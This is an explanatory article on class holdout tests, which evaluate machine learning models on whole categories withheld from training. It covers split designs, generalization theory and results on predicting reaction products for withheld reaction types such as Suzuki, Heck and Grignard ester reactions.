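# Testing machine learning models on whole classes left out of training

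## How a class holdout test works

A class holdout tests a machine learning model on a kind of example that its developers kept out of training. Models learn a task from recorded examples. A program trained on a million chemical reactions, for instance, adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict the product of a reaction from the starting materials. To run a class holdout on this program, a researcher removes every record of one category, such as every reaction of one named type, trains the program on the rest, and scores it on the removed category. Researchers run the same test with families of materials, protein shapes and kinds of mathematics problem. They use it to learn how a model will perform on something its training data do not contain, which is often where they most want to use it and where the usual test gives them little information.

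### The random split

A model may have memorised its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones. Developers therefore train the model on one part of their data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. If a team uses a score to choose between two versions of its model, the data that produced that score count as development data.

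Most teams use a random split, in which they shuffle the records and set aside a tenth or a fifth of them for testing. Both parts then contain the same categories in about the same proportions. Researchers call this test in-distribution because the test data come from the same source and mixture as the training data. A test on data from a different source or mixture is out-of-distribution.

A random split gives a fair estimate of how a model will perform on new data if the examples are independent of one another, but scientific records seldom are. A patent may list many variants of one reaction, proteins descend from common ancestors, and laboratories make new versions of a promising compound by adding a little of something else. When such records are split at random, a test example will usually have a similar example in the training set. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), writing about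 materials, compared that similar example to a "lookup table". They used the cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures, as their example. One cuprate in the training set is enough for a good estimate of all the others, so a model can score well on cuprates without capturing anything about why they superconduct.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *ReLaG*, used artificial data to measure how much a random split inflates test scores. They generated 15,000 peptides (short protein chains) in 1,000 families, each descended by mutation from one ancestor, and computed every peptide's label from its sequence. They then generated a second set, with its own families, to represent the data a model would meet in use. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and true labels was 0.86 on the test set and 0.74 on the second set, and 98.4%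 of the test peptides had a close relative in training. When the team kept each family whole on one side of the split, the two correlations agreed to within about 0.01. The evidence from real data is less direct because real datasets rarely come with a second set, but across real collections of molecules and proteins, a random split still left 79 to 82% of test examples with a near neighbour in training.

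The inflation can also change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) tested models that predict how strongly a peptide acts against microbes. Under a random split, a neural network beat a simple linear model, with a correlation of 0.664 against 0.599. Under a split that kept similar peptides together, both fell to roughly 0.51 and the linear model came out slightly ahead. The network's whole advantage apparently came from overlap between the training and test sets.

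Reshuffling the data and averaging the scores does not show how well a model will do on new patients. Suppose, as Baygin and colleagues do, that a dataset holds 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new patients, it contains 30 independent cases, however often someone reshuffles the recordings. The repeated scores will be close to one another, but they will all measure how the model does on people whose recordings were also in its training data.

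### The procedure

A class holdout replaces chance with a deliberate choice of what the model will lack:

1. Choose a taxonomy, that is, a rule that assigns every example to a category.
2. Take one category out of the data completely, and divide it into a small part and a test part.
3. Train the model on everything else.
4. Score it on the test part.
5. Train a second copy of the model with the small part added back, and score that copy on the same test part.
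6. Do the same for the next category.

The second copy's score is the seen-class baseline. The extrapolation gap is the seen-class baseline minus the score with the category withheld.

*Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to reactions from US patents. Its model reads the starting materials as a string of characters and writes the product as another. The team trained the model from scratch, which matters because pretraining data may include the withheld class. They classified the reactions with NameRxn, a rule-based system with three levels, from broad ("C-C bond formation") through a named family (the Suzuki reactions, which join two carbon fragments) to a specific variant ("Chloro Suzuki coupling"). They discarded the roughly one quarter of records that NameRxn could not classify, since some might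 have belonged to the class they meant to withhold. They then withheld five classes, one at a time, using a million training reactions each time and putting back 1,000 reactions of the class for the baseline. They chose the model's settings on a split with no class withheld, so a little information about every class influenced the design, though hardly enough to teach a model a reaction.

The score was top-k accuracy, the share of test cases in which the recorded answer is among the model's k highest-ranked predictions. When all Grignard ester reactions, in which a magnesium compound attacks an ester, were withheld from training, top-1 accuracy on that class was 10%. With 1,000 of them put back, it was 85%. The difference, 75 percentage points, is the extrapolation gap. For triflyloxy Suzuki couplings, a narrow variant of the Suzuki reaction, accuracy rose from 83% to 85%, a gap of 2 points.

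### Why the baseline matters

Some classes are hard even for a model that has trained on them. The Heck reaction, another way of joining carbon fragments, can give several products that contain the same atoms in slightly different arrangements, and the model has to predict the right one. Top-1 accuracy on Heck reactions was only 63% when the model had trained on them and 7% when they were withheld. The 7% is slightly lower than the figure for Grignard esters, but the 56-point drop is much smaller. Comparing only the withheld accuracies would make Heck reactions seem harder to generalize to, because those figures include difficulty that remains even with training.

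A team that skips the baseline usually compares the score on the withheld class with the score on ordinary test data. The gap between them reflects both how unfamiliar the class is and how hard it is to recognize. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which training and test data come from different places, gives an example in which a model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If wheat is denser in the North American fields, heads there are harder to pick out, and the score would drop even for a model trained only on North American wheat. Holding the test photographs fixed and changing only the training data separates the two effects. Accuracy was 63.3% when the training data included some of the test region's photographs and 49.6% when it didn't, so unfamiliarity accounts for 13.7 points.

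Sometimes almost none of a performance gap comes from the choice of training data. WILDS tested models that used New York police stop records to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. Performance varied widely between racial groups and between places. Training models on the groups with the worst scores did not narrow the gap, which suggests that the records for those groups were noisier.

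The baseline also has a weakness, because researchers have to decide how many examples to put back. With a thousand reactions in a training set of a million, the model sees the class, but only rarely. Putting back more might raise the baseline and widen the gap, so gaps from studies that put back different amounts are not directly comparable.

### An invented example

The dataset and model in this example are invented. The dataset holds 400 puzzles, 100 for each of the letters A, B, C and D. Each puzzle pairs a letter with a number from 2 to 101. For A the answer is the number plus 3, for B it is twice the number, for C the number minus 1, and for D its square, so the answer to "A 5" is 8 and the answer to "D 5" is 25. The model derives a rule for each letter from that letter's training puzzles and stores it. If it gets a letter for which it has no stored rule, it returns the number unchanged.

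Under a random split of the 400 puzzles, with 320 for training and 80 for testing, all four letters appear in training. The model stores a correct rule for each letter and scores 100%. When D is withheld, the model trains on the other 300 puzzles and has no rule for D, so it answers "D 7" with 7 instead of 49. It scores 0% on the D puzzles, and the same happens when A, B or C is withheld. If ten D puzzles are put back into training, the model scores 100% on the other 90. For each of the four letters, the seen-class baseline is therefore 100% and the extrapolation gap is 100 percentage points.

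The 100% from the random split was accurate. It described the model's performance on new puzzles of the four familiar kinds, and anyone who took it as a forecast for a fifth letter would have been badly wrong. (In this dataset no model could do much better, since nothing in the rules for A, B and C points to the rule for D. Real classes usually have more in common.)

### Splits by document, author and date

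Several other ways of dividing data fall between the random split and the class holdout, and the right one depends on what will be new when people use the model. Bradshaw and colleagues compared the main ones on the same kind of patent data.

In a document split, all the reactions from one patent go to the same side. The score estimates how well the model will do on a patent it has never seen, which is the usual situation for a chemist checking a proposed synthesis. An author split keeps everything a chemist has filed on the same side, so it tests the model on an unfamiliar research group with its own habits. Top-1 accuracy was 65% under the random split, 58% by document and 55% by author. The team had already removed exact duplicates, so the ten-point drop from the random split to the author split came from related reactions.

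A time split trains the model on records up to a given date and tests it on later ones. It estimates how well a model built today will perform on records from coming years. In the patent data, accuracy fell further as the time since the cutoff grew. This fall reflects several changes at once, as new reaction types appear, old ones go in and out of fashion, and chemists move on to different starting materials. A time split is also a document split, because each patent has only one publication year and every patent after the cutoff is new to the model. Bradshaw's team therefore also held out whole patents for the test sets from earlier years. Otherwise, accuracy would have dropped sharply at the cutoff for a reason unrelated to time.

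Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of splitting data to test models that predict a compound's biological activity from its structure. The time split came closest to true prospective prediction, meaning prediction of results that nobody had yet. Random selection gave estimates that were too optimistic, and Sheridan's version of leaving a class out gave estimates that were too pessimistic. This is plausible because most of next year's cases will belong to existing categories. A class-holdout score is therefore a poor estimate of a model's average performance next year, but it does measure performance on a new category.

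A class holdout test does not fully recreate the conditions under which a class was discovered. Suppose chemists discovered reaction type A, then B, then C. A model with B withheld still trains on C, which the discoverers of B did not have and whose discovery may have depended on B. For this reason, Bradshaw and colleagues recommend using several splits together. The literature review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) likewise ties the choice of split to the purpose of the evaluation.

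### Who draws the classes, and how finely

The result of a class holdout test depends on how someone chose to divide the examples into classes, and a different division can reverse it. The filing-cabinet model scored 0% on every withheld letter in the invented puzzles. If the puzzles are instead classified by size, and the 200 whose numbers exceed 51 are withheld, the same model still has examples of all four letters in training. It therefore stores all four rules and scores 100% on a class that was absent from training.

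How finely the classes are divided matters as much. With only the triflyloxy variant withheld, the reaction model could draw on thousands of other Suzuki couplings, and the gap was 2 points. With the entire Suzuki family withheld, the gap on that family was 25 points (51% against 76%). Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, varied the grouping more systematically. On one of their three datasets, which contains the energies needed to remove an atom from a crystal, they trained the same kind of model under increasingly strict rules for what to withhold. The average error rose from random splits to unseen crystal structures, then to unseen combinations of elements, and finally to single elements absent from training, where it was about 2.5 times the random-split figure.

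Human categories can also fail to reflect the similarities that a model uses. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests in which they withheld an element, a region of the periodic table or a type of crystal symmetry. Scores were good in most tests, and the team thinks this is because most of the withheld materials still lay in regions that the training data covered well. For example, a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another symmetry class, so removing every cubic crystal from the training data leaves near-copies under a different label.

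An algorithm can draw the groups by measured similarity, as in leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, but it needs a threshold for how similar the members of a group must be. In Lavertu and colleagues' method, a looser threshold merges families into coarser groups and a tighter one breaks them up. Test scores also differ between computed groups and human ones. In *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025), which tested models on predicting the attributes of concepts, scores fell substantially when the data was split along human category labels and were significantly higher when it was split into groups from a clustering algorithm. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes withholding mechanisms and research structures as well as topics, because the same method may solve problems on different topics and would remain in the training data if only one topic were removed.

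Researchers disagree over how to interpret the scores. Some take low scores as evidence that models only interpolate, meaning they predict only within the region their training data cover. Chen and Jung (2024), in *Assessing the Extrapolation Capability of Template-Free Retrosynthesis Models*, found top-10 accuracy below 1% on reactions whose pattern was absent from training, and concluded that such models need substantial improvement before anyone can confidently say they extrapolate. Others take high scores as a sign that models can discover. Su, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducing the invention of a named reaction*, reported 55.7% top-1 accuracy on the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction type their model had not seen, and presented the result as a re-enactment of the human invention. Both results need some qualification. The 70 to 79% that Chen and Jung give for comparison comes from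 different, more familiar reactions, so it is not a seen-class baseline. Su's team had first given its model extra training on the two older reactions that led the human inventor to the new one.

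## What theory says about predicting a class never seen

Many rules can fit the same training data perfectly but give different answers on a class missing from the data. More data from the same classes will not show which rule is right. When a model does well on a withheld class, that class shares some structure with the training classes, and the model's design or training led it to a rule that uses this structure. Most of the theory is about what that structure must be.

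### Why the data leave the answer open

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the simple example of a neural network trained on values of sin(x) for x between −π and π. Over that range, the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880 stays within about 0.007 of the sine, so a little noise in the data makes the two impossible to tell apart. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Testing the network on more points between −π and π would not show whether it had learned something closer to the sine or to the polynomial.

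The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed an early form of this problem in 1946. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue", roughly for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards, and pointed out that every green emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a modern version, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. A rule that always gives the right animal fits these photographs, but so does a rule that gives the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is any other colour. A network can represent the second rule almost as easily as the first. Nobody expects a real classifier to fail like this, but the classical theorems cannot rule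 it out, because they assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, proved that some way of dividing the data will always cause this trouble. Take any three different yes-or-no rules over an infinite set of possible inputs. On each input at least two of the three must agree, since there are only two answers, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. Now draw the training set, of a million examples or any other number, entirely from the inputs on which that pair agrees. The training data look the same whichever of the two rules is true, so whatever the learner concludes will be wrong for at least one of them. Having few candidate rules does not help, and neither does a large training set. Yang's team concludes that a guarantee has to cover the candidate rules and the split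 together. (The theorem shows only that a bad split exists. A chemist who withholds the Suzuki reactions may have chosen a much kinder one.)

### Indicators and attributes

A model can use a similarity between two classes only if it appears in the representation, the list of numbers that describes each example. A common representation of a material has one number for each chemical element. *Deep Learning Model for Finding New Superconductors* (2018) illustrates this with a fictional compound, H₂He₃, which becomes a list of 118 numbers with a 2 in hydrogen's place, a 3 in helium's and zeros everywhere else. The list contains the amount of each element but no information about the elements' properties.

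The following numbers are invented. Four elements each have a size and a charge, and the model must predict some property. Element S is left out of training.

| Element | Size | Charge | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| S (withheld) | 2 | 2 | 30 |

A linear model with one indicator for each of the four elements predicts each element's value as that element's weight. Training sets the weights for P, Q and R to 15, 25 and 20. It adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, and the input for S is 0 in every training example, so the weight for S keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, the model predicts 0 for S, no matter how many more measurements of P, Q and R are added.

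A linear model that describes elements by their attributes predicts a × size + b × charge. The training data require that a + b = 15, 2a + b = 25 and a + 2b = 20, and the only solution is a = 10 and b = 5. The model predicts 20 + 10 = 30 for S, which is correct even though S was not in the training data.

This prediction assumes that size and charge are what matters and that their effects add up. Neither assumption came from the data. If S is magnetic, the other three are not, and magnetism adds 12 to the property, then the true value for S is 42, but the model still predicts 30. Adding a column for magnetism would not help, because it would hold 0 for every training element and training would never change its weight. An attribute that only the withheld class has is therefore no more useful than an indicator for that class.

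Results on real materials agree with this. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (2024) compares plain indicators with encodings that carry more information about the elements. The indicators did reasonably well on in-distribution tests and consistently worse on out-of-distribution ones. The superconductor work addressed this problem by laying out each compound's composition on the periodic table, so that the network could pick up similarities between elements. A better representation also solves the sine problem. If the network receives the pair (sin x, cos x) in place of x, every x becomes a point on a circle, and the values from π to 3π land on the same circle as the training values. This turns extrapolation into interpolation, but only because whoever chose the pair already knew that the function repeats.

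### The rule a network settles on

A network that can represent the true rule may still learn a different one. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, using strings of +1s and −1s as inputs. The network trains on essentially every string in one part of the space and none in the rest, so neither noise nor a shortage of examples can explain a failure.

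Suppose that the true answer is x₁ times x₂, and that x₂ is always 1 in training.

| x₁ | x₂ | Truth (x₁ × x₂) | The rule "answer x₁" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |

The rule "answer x₁" is right on every training case and wrong on every withheld one, which is worse than guessing. It is one of many rules that fit the training cases. If f is the true rule, then f + (1 − x₂)Δ fits them equally well for any function Δ, because 1 − x₂ is 0 throughout training. Choosing Δ = x₁ turns the true rule, x₁x₂, into x₁.

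Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Abbe and colleagues found that, among the functions that fit the training data, the networks they studied tend towards the one with the least weight on high-degree products, which in the table is x₁. They proved this for three simplified models, including the random features model, in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer trains. Each random feature contains only a small component of any high-degree product, so building such a product takes large weights in the last layer. Training from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest weights, so it favours low-degree products.

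Their evidence for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, was experimental. In one test with 15 inputs, the answer was the product of two of them, and the team withheld every string in which both were −1. The transformer learned a rule very close to "add the two inputs and subtract 1". That rule is right for the three combinations in training but gives −3 for the withheld one, where the answer is 1. The preference for low-degree rules is a tendency that depends on the set-up. Very large learning rates and some other architectures put more weight on high-degree products.

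Theoretical results for transformers are more recent. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity, meaning that flipping a single input seldom changes the output. In its experiments, the bias persisted after training. A product of ±1 inputs has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input flips the output. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, proved that transformers can generalise well on low-degree functions, though for an idealised learner.

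The preference can be overridden. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer on the product of two inputs with one combination withheld. Over five runs, it scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the withheld one. They then added a mask, a set of adjustable numbers that steers which inputs the network combines, and chose its starting values by hand to suit the task. This raised the score on the withheld combination to 100%. When they put the same hint into the network's ordinary starting weights instead, training erased it and the score stayed at 0%.

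All these runs used the same training data, so the design alone moved the withheld score from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that a collapse on a withheld class need not be a limit of the architecture. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could find a similar fix for a class whose rule nobody knows, because the mask's designers knew the rule. The preference for low degree also isn't a defect in itself, since it would have produced a perfect score on the withheld cases if the true rule had been x₁ alone. A class holdout therefore partly measures whether the withheld class happens to follow the simplest rule that fits the other classes.

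### Inside and outside the training data

Researchers often describe such failures by saying that networks interpolate and do not extrapolate. Barnard and Wessels used this distinction as early as 1992, in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, to explain the odd behavior of networks in a diagnosis application, which they blamed on a mismatch between the technique and the task.

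The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is usually defined geometrically. Each training example is a point whose coordinates are the numbers in its representation. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting for a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is extrapolation. In the invented table of elements, P, Q and R form a triangle and S lies outside it, so the attribute model extrapolated correctly.

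In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed that in high dimension almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points. They used a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the others unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

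Real data behaved the same way. ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, describes each picture by 512 numbers. When Balestriero's team kept 10 of these, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test pictures lay inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Those test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point about in-distribution data in general. In high dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary, so a new example usually falls outside the hull of the earlier ones. Being outside the hull therefore doesn't distinguish a class holdout from a random split, since nearly every test example is outside it in both. When inputs are strings of ±1, this is true of every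 unseen string, because each string is a corner of a cube and no corner is an average of the others. Any string missing from training therefore counts as extrapolation, whether it was left out by chance or by a researcher.

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current models are already extrapolating, often very successfully, and that the hull is a poor guide to performance. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagreed that the models are extrapolating, because most test examples lay inside the hull in a space derived from the activity of a network's last hidden layer. But a test example's closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than the hull did, so the two sides agree that the hull is the wrong test. Closeness in a model's learned representation is a more useful test, and materials researchers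 have applied it to withheld families.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that learning can succeed well outside the training region, even in high dimension, when the target function is holomorphic. A holomorphic function is so smooth that its exact values in any small region determine it everywhere else. The guarantee depends on how regular the function is and where the test points lie. A rule that assigns products to types of reaction has no obvious smoothness of this kind.

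### A bound on error in a new domain

The best-known guarantee for new kinds of data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the data a model trains on the source and the new data the target, and they consider yes-or-no rules drawn from some fixed collection. With high probability, every rule in the collection satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

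- The source error is how often the rule is wrong on the kind of data it trained on.
- The divergence measures how differently the two domains look to this collection of rules. For each pair of rules, compare how often the two disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data. The divergence is twice the largest difference over all pairs, so half of it is at most 1. Estimating it takes no labels, only examples from both domains.
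- The sampling term allows for estimating the divergence from a finite number of examples. It shrinks as that number grows and increases with the complexity of the collection.
- λ (lambda) is the combined source and target error of the one rule in the collection that does best on the two together.

Suppose the four terms are 2%, 5%, 1% and 3%. The rule then makes errors on at most 11% of the target data.

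An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee once its right-hand side reaches 1. A large λ can cause this. It means that no single rule does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone then offers no hope of finding a good rule for the target. λ includes the error on target data, so nobody can check it without labels from the new class.

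The bound can also be uninformative because the divergence is large, as it tends to be when whole classes are withheld. The rules x₁ and x₁x₂ from the table agree on every training case and disagree on every withheld one, so half the divergence is 1, the largest value possible. λ is 0, because x₁x₂ is right everywhere. The bound therefore limits the error only to at most 100%. Ma and colleagues' two transformers, one always wrong on the withheld combination and the other always right, are both consistent with such a bound, so it gives no reason to predict failure.

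Aaronson and colleagues think the small-divergence condition almost never holds in the cases people care about, and the red pixel alone violates it. They replaced it with a condition on the features. Suppose the true rule depends on only a few of the available features, and the learner considers only rules that use equally few. Given enough training examples, any such rule that fits them will also do well on new data, provided the new data match the training data on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use. The other features can change. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of available features.

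This explains why a change in the pixel is harmless if the learner looks for one-feature rules. The rule "cat or dog" uses one feature, and the perverse alternative uses two. The same reasoning applies to a withheld class that differs from the rest only in irrelevant ways. It does not apply to x₁x₂, where the withheld cases differ in a feature that the true rule uses. The interesting classes in science will often differ in such a feature too.

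### Counting classes as well as examples

The results so far concern one source and one target, but a training set usually contains many classes, and their number matters separately from the number of examples. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, modelled a learner that faces a series of related tasks, such as recognising one handwritten character after another. The learner uses the early tasks to choose a set of candidate rules for later ones. Baxter proved that this set is likely to contain good rules for new tasks if the learner has seen enough tasks and enough examples of each. In this theorem, the required number of tasks does not fall as the examples per task increase. A training set of a million reactions is therefore small, when measured by number of tasks, if the reactions belong to a handful of types.

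The theorem's form is more useful than its figures. With the constants in the proof, a guarantee to within ten percentage points would take more than 50,000 tasks. That many is sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. The learner must also train on some examples of each new task, though fewer than it would need without the earlier tasks. In an earlier experiment by Baxter and Bartlett, a system learned a measure of distance from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others. This setup is closer to the seen-class baseline, where a few examples go back into training, than to a class holdout.

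Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, dropped the extra training and asked how many domains a learner must see before a single fixed rule works on nearly all the unseen ones. They assumed that some rule does reasonably well on all of them. Suppose that, for any chosen part of a group of domains, some candidate rule does well on that part and badly on the rest. Success on the domains seen so far is then weak evidence about the next one. The size of the largest such group determines how many domains the learner needs, up to logarithmic factors. When all the domains closely resemble one another, the largest such group is a single domain.

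They also require a low error on nearly every domain, whereas most earlier work required only a low average. An average error of 25% could mean no errors on three quarters of the domains and 100% error on the rest, so an average over withheld classes can hide complete failure on some of them.

Baxter and Dwork's team both assume that the new class is drawn at random from the same family as the training classes. This fits a researcher who withholds recorded classes one at a time, chosen at random. The assumption may fail for an undiscovered reaction type, which could be missing from the records because it is unlike the known ones.

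## Predicting the products of reaction types left out of training

Organic chemistry is unusually well suited to class holdouts because chemists have sorted reactions into named types for more than a century, and patents record millions of examples with both the starting materials and the main product. Bradshaw and colleagues tested a wider range of splits of such records than earlier work on reaction prediction had, then worked out why their model failed on some withheld classes and did well on others.

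They were responding to a mismatch between published scores and everyday use. On standard benchmarks, the best models had the recorded product among their top five answers more than 95% of the time, and some matched or outperformed human chemists. But the same kind of model sometimes proposed products a chemist would find absurd when it was given unfamiliar chemistry.

### Reading reactants, writing products

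The model's input and output are written in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO and acetic acid is CC(=O)O. The two react to form ethyl acetate, so given the input "CC(=O)O.CCO", the model should output "CCOC(C)=O". The input also includes solvents and catalysts, with no labels to distinguish them from the reactants.

The model is a transformer. Its encoder turns the input into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the output one symbol at a time, using probabilities that depend on the input and on what it has written so far. A method called beam search keeps the five most likely partial strings at each step and returns five ranked answers. Since one molecule can have several valid strings (OCC is also ethanol), the team converted predictions and records to a standard form before comparing them.

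Bradshaw and colleagues built a close variant of the Molecular Transformer, a widely used model from 2019. They tried 100 combinations of settings but kept to sizes that fit on one graphics processor and did not aim for a record score. On an older open benchmark, their model reached 87.1% top-1 accuracy, comparable to the Molecular Transformer, so poor training can't explain its failures on withheld classes.

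The reactions came from Pistachio, a proprietary database that NextMove Software compiles from patents. The team kept only granted US patents and dropped uninformative entries, such as those in which a molecule only gains or loses a proton. Among duplicates, it usually kept the earliest complete record. That left just over 2.8 million reactions from more than 200,000 patents by nearly 180,000 authors.

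### New patents, new authors, new years

The top-1 scores were 65% on the random split, 58% on new patents and 55% on new authors. Allowing five guesses raised them to 77%, 70% and 67%, so the gaps between them stayed the same.

The size of the drop depends partly on how the team sampled. It filled its sets with whole patents, using as few as it could, so a test reaction in the random split had most of the other reactions from its patent in the training set. If the team had drawn a million reactions one by one from the full database, the training set would have held fewer of these related reactions, and results on the random split would probably have been worse. The team chose whole patents because the complete database has the same structure. The number of reactions does not describe a training set very well, because a million reactions from 70,000 patents cover less chemistry than a million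 from 200,000.

For the time splits, the team trained 13 models, with cutoffs every two years from 1996 to 2020, and tested each on 3,000 reactions per year from 1976 on. Each model trained on just under 250,000 reactions, the number available for the earliest cutoff. Accuracy rose gradually through the years a model had trained on and began to fall only after its cutoff. The 1996 model still correctly predicted some reactions from nearly 25 years later, probably because chemists kept using many of the same ones.

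When every training set was fixed at 250,000 reactions, models with early cutoffs did better on reactions from 1975 to 1990 than models with late cutoffs, because the early-cutoff models' training reactions covered fewer years. This advantage disappeared when each model trained on all the reactions up to its cutoff.

### One reaction's arrival in the patents

A time split mixes many changes together, so Bradshaw and colleagues used it to study a single reaction. The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction uses a palladium catalyst to attach a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring (a flat, stable ring such as benzene). Chemists first reported it in 1994, and it took years to spread through the patents. The team tested all 13 models on about 16,000 examples of the reaction that none of them had trained on.

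| Training cutoff | Buchwald–Hartwig reactions in training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 5% |
| 2000 | 26 | 15% |
| 2004 | 126 | 24% |
| 2008 | 306 | 32% |
| 2012 | 714 | 40% |
| 2016 | 1,251 | 55% |
| 2018 | 1,684 | 64% |
| 2020 | 1,750 | 62% |

With a single example of the reaction in training, the model's first answer was correct 5.2% of the time, and at least one of its five answers was correct 8.2% of the time. The team took this above-zero accuracy as a sign that other reactions carry some information about this one. That is chemically plausible, since older, palladium-free reactions also replace a halogen on a ring with an amine and can give the same product.

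Accuracy may have risen across the table partly because the later models also trained on more recent chemistry of every other kind, including other palladium reactions, and not only because they saw more examples of this reaction type. Even so, accuracy was still rising between 714 and 1,684 examples, which suggests that a baseline with 1,000 examples returned to the training set understates the extrapolation gap.

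### Five withheld classes

NameRxn, which supplied the withheld classes, is a proprietary library of hand-written rules that classifies reactions at three levels. For example, code 3 covers reactions that form a carbon–carbon bond, 3.1 covers the Suzuki reactions among them, and 3.1.2 covers chloro Suzuki couplings. NameRxn classified only 74% of the patent reactions. It classified more of the recent academic reactions in *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (2026), at 89.3% of 9,296 reactions published from 2025 on, each with a single reacting site. The paper attributes this rate to more than a decade of manual curation.

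Rules like these can only assign a reaction to a class that somebody has already described. Such a test therefore includes only classes that chemists understood well enough to write rules for, and the more unusual reactions may be in the unclassified quarter that the team discarded.

Bradshaw and colleagues withheld whole branches or sets of codes. For the Grignard esters they removed four codes, including separate ones for the chlorine, bromine and iodine versions, and for the Heck reactions they removed all codes under 3.2. The test sets ranged from about 1,000 reactions (Grignard esters) to 10,000 (chloro Suzuki and all Suzuki).

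| Withheld class | Top-1, withheld | Top-1, baseline | Gap in points | Top-5, withheld | Top-5, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triflyloxy Suzuki | 83% | 85% | 2 | 94% | 94% |
| Chloro Suzuki | 74% | 81% | 7 | 88% | 92% |
| All Suzuki | 51% | 76% | 25 | 72% | 89% |
| Heck | 7% | 63% | 56 | 40% | 89% |
| Grignard ester | 10% | 85% | 75 | 28% | 93% |

The results for Heck reactions changed most when the model was allowed five guesses. The model's first guess was right 7% of the time, but the recorded product was among the five 40% of the time, which suggests that the model often had roughly the right reaction but ranked the wrong version of the product first. The gap for Grignard reactions stayed large even with five guesses.

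Five classes, three of them overlapping, are too few to estimate how well a model performs on a typical unseen reaction type. The table is more useful for studying what distinguishes the small gaps from the large ones, and the team ran further experiments on each case.

### Why the Suzuki variants were easy

A Suzuki coupling uses a palladium catalyst to join two carbon fragments. One fragment carries a boron group, and the other carries a group that leaves during the reaction, which may be bromine, chlorine, iodine or triflyloxy (a group containing sulphur and fluorine). Neither the boron group nor the leaving group appears in the product, so the product is the same whichever group left. A model trained on thousands of bromo Suzuki couplings can predict the product of a chloro one by treating the chlorine as it would a bromine.

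To check this explanation, Bradshaw and colleagues tested the model on the chloro and triflyloxy couplings after training it on three different sets. One set included examples of the same variant, one included only the other Suzuki variants, and one had no Suzuki reactions. Removing only the variant being tested lowered the score by less than 10 points, while removing the whole family lowered it far more, so the model was evidently learning about Suzuki reactions as a group.

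The chloro couplings lost more than the triflyloxy ones, 7 points against 2. One likely reason is that chlorine on an aromatic ring often survives a reaction untouched, so the rest of the data contain plenty of cases in which the right answer is to leave it alone. Triflyloxy groups are there mostly to be replaced. (The 2-point gap, measured on about 3,000 reactions, is also close to the smallest that a test of that size can detect.)

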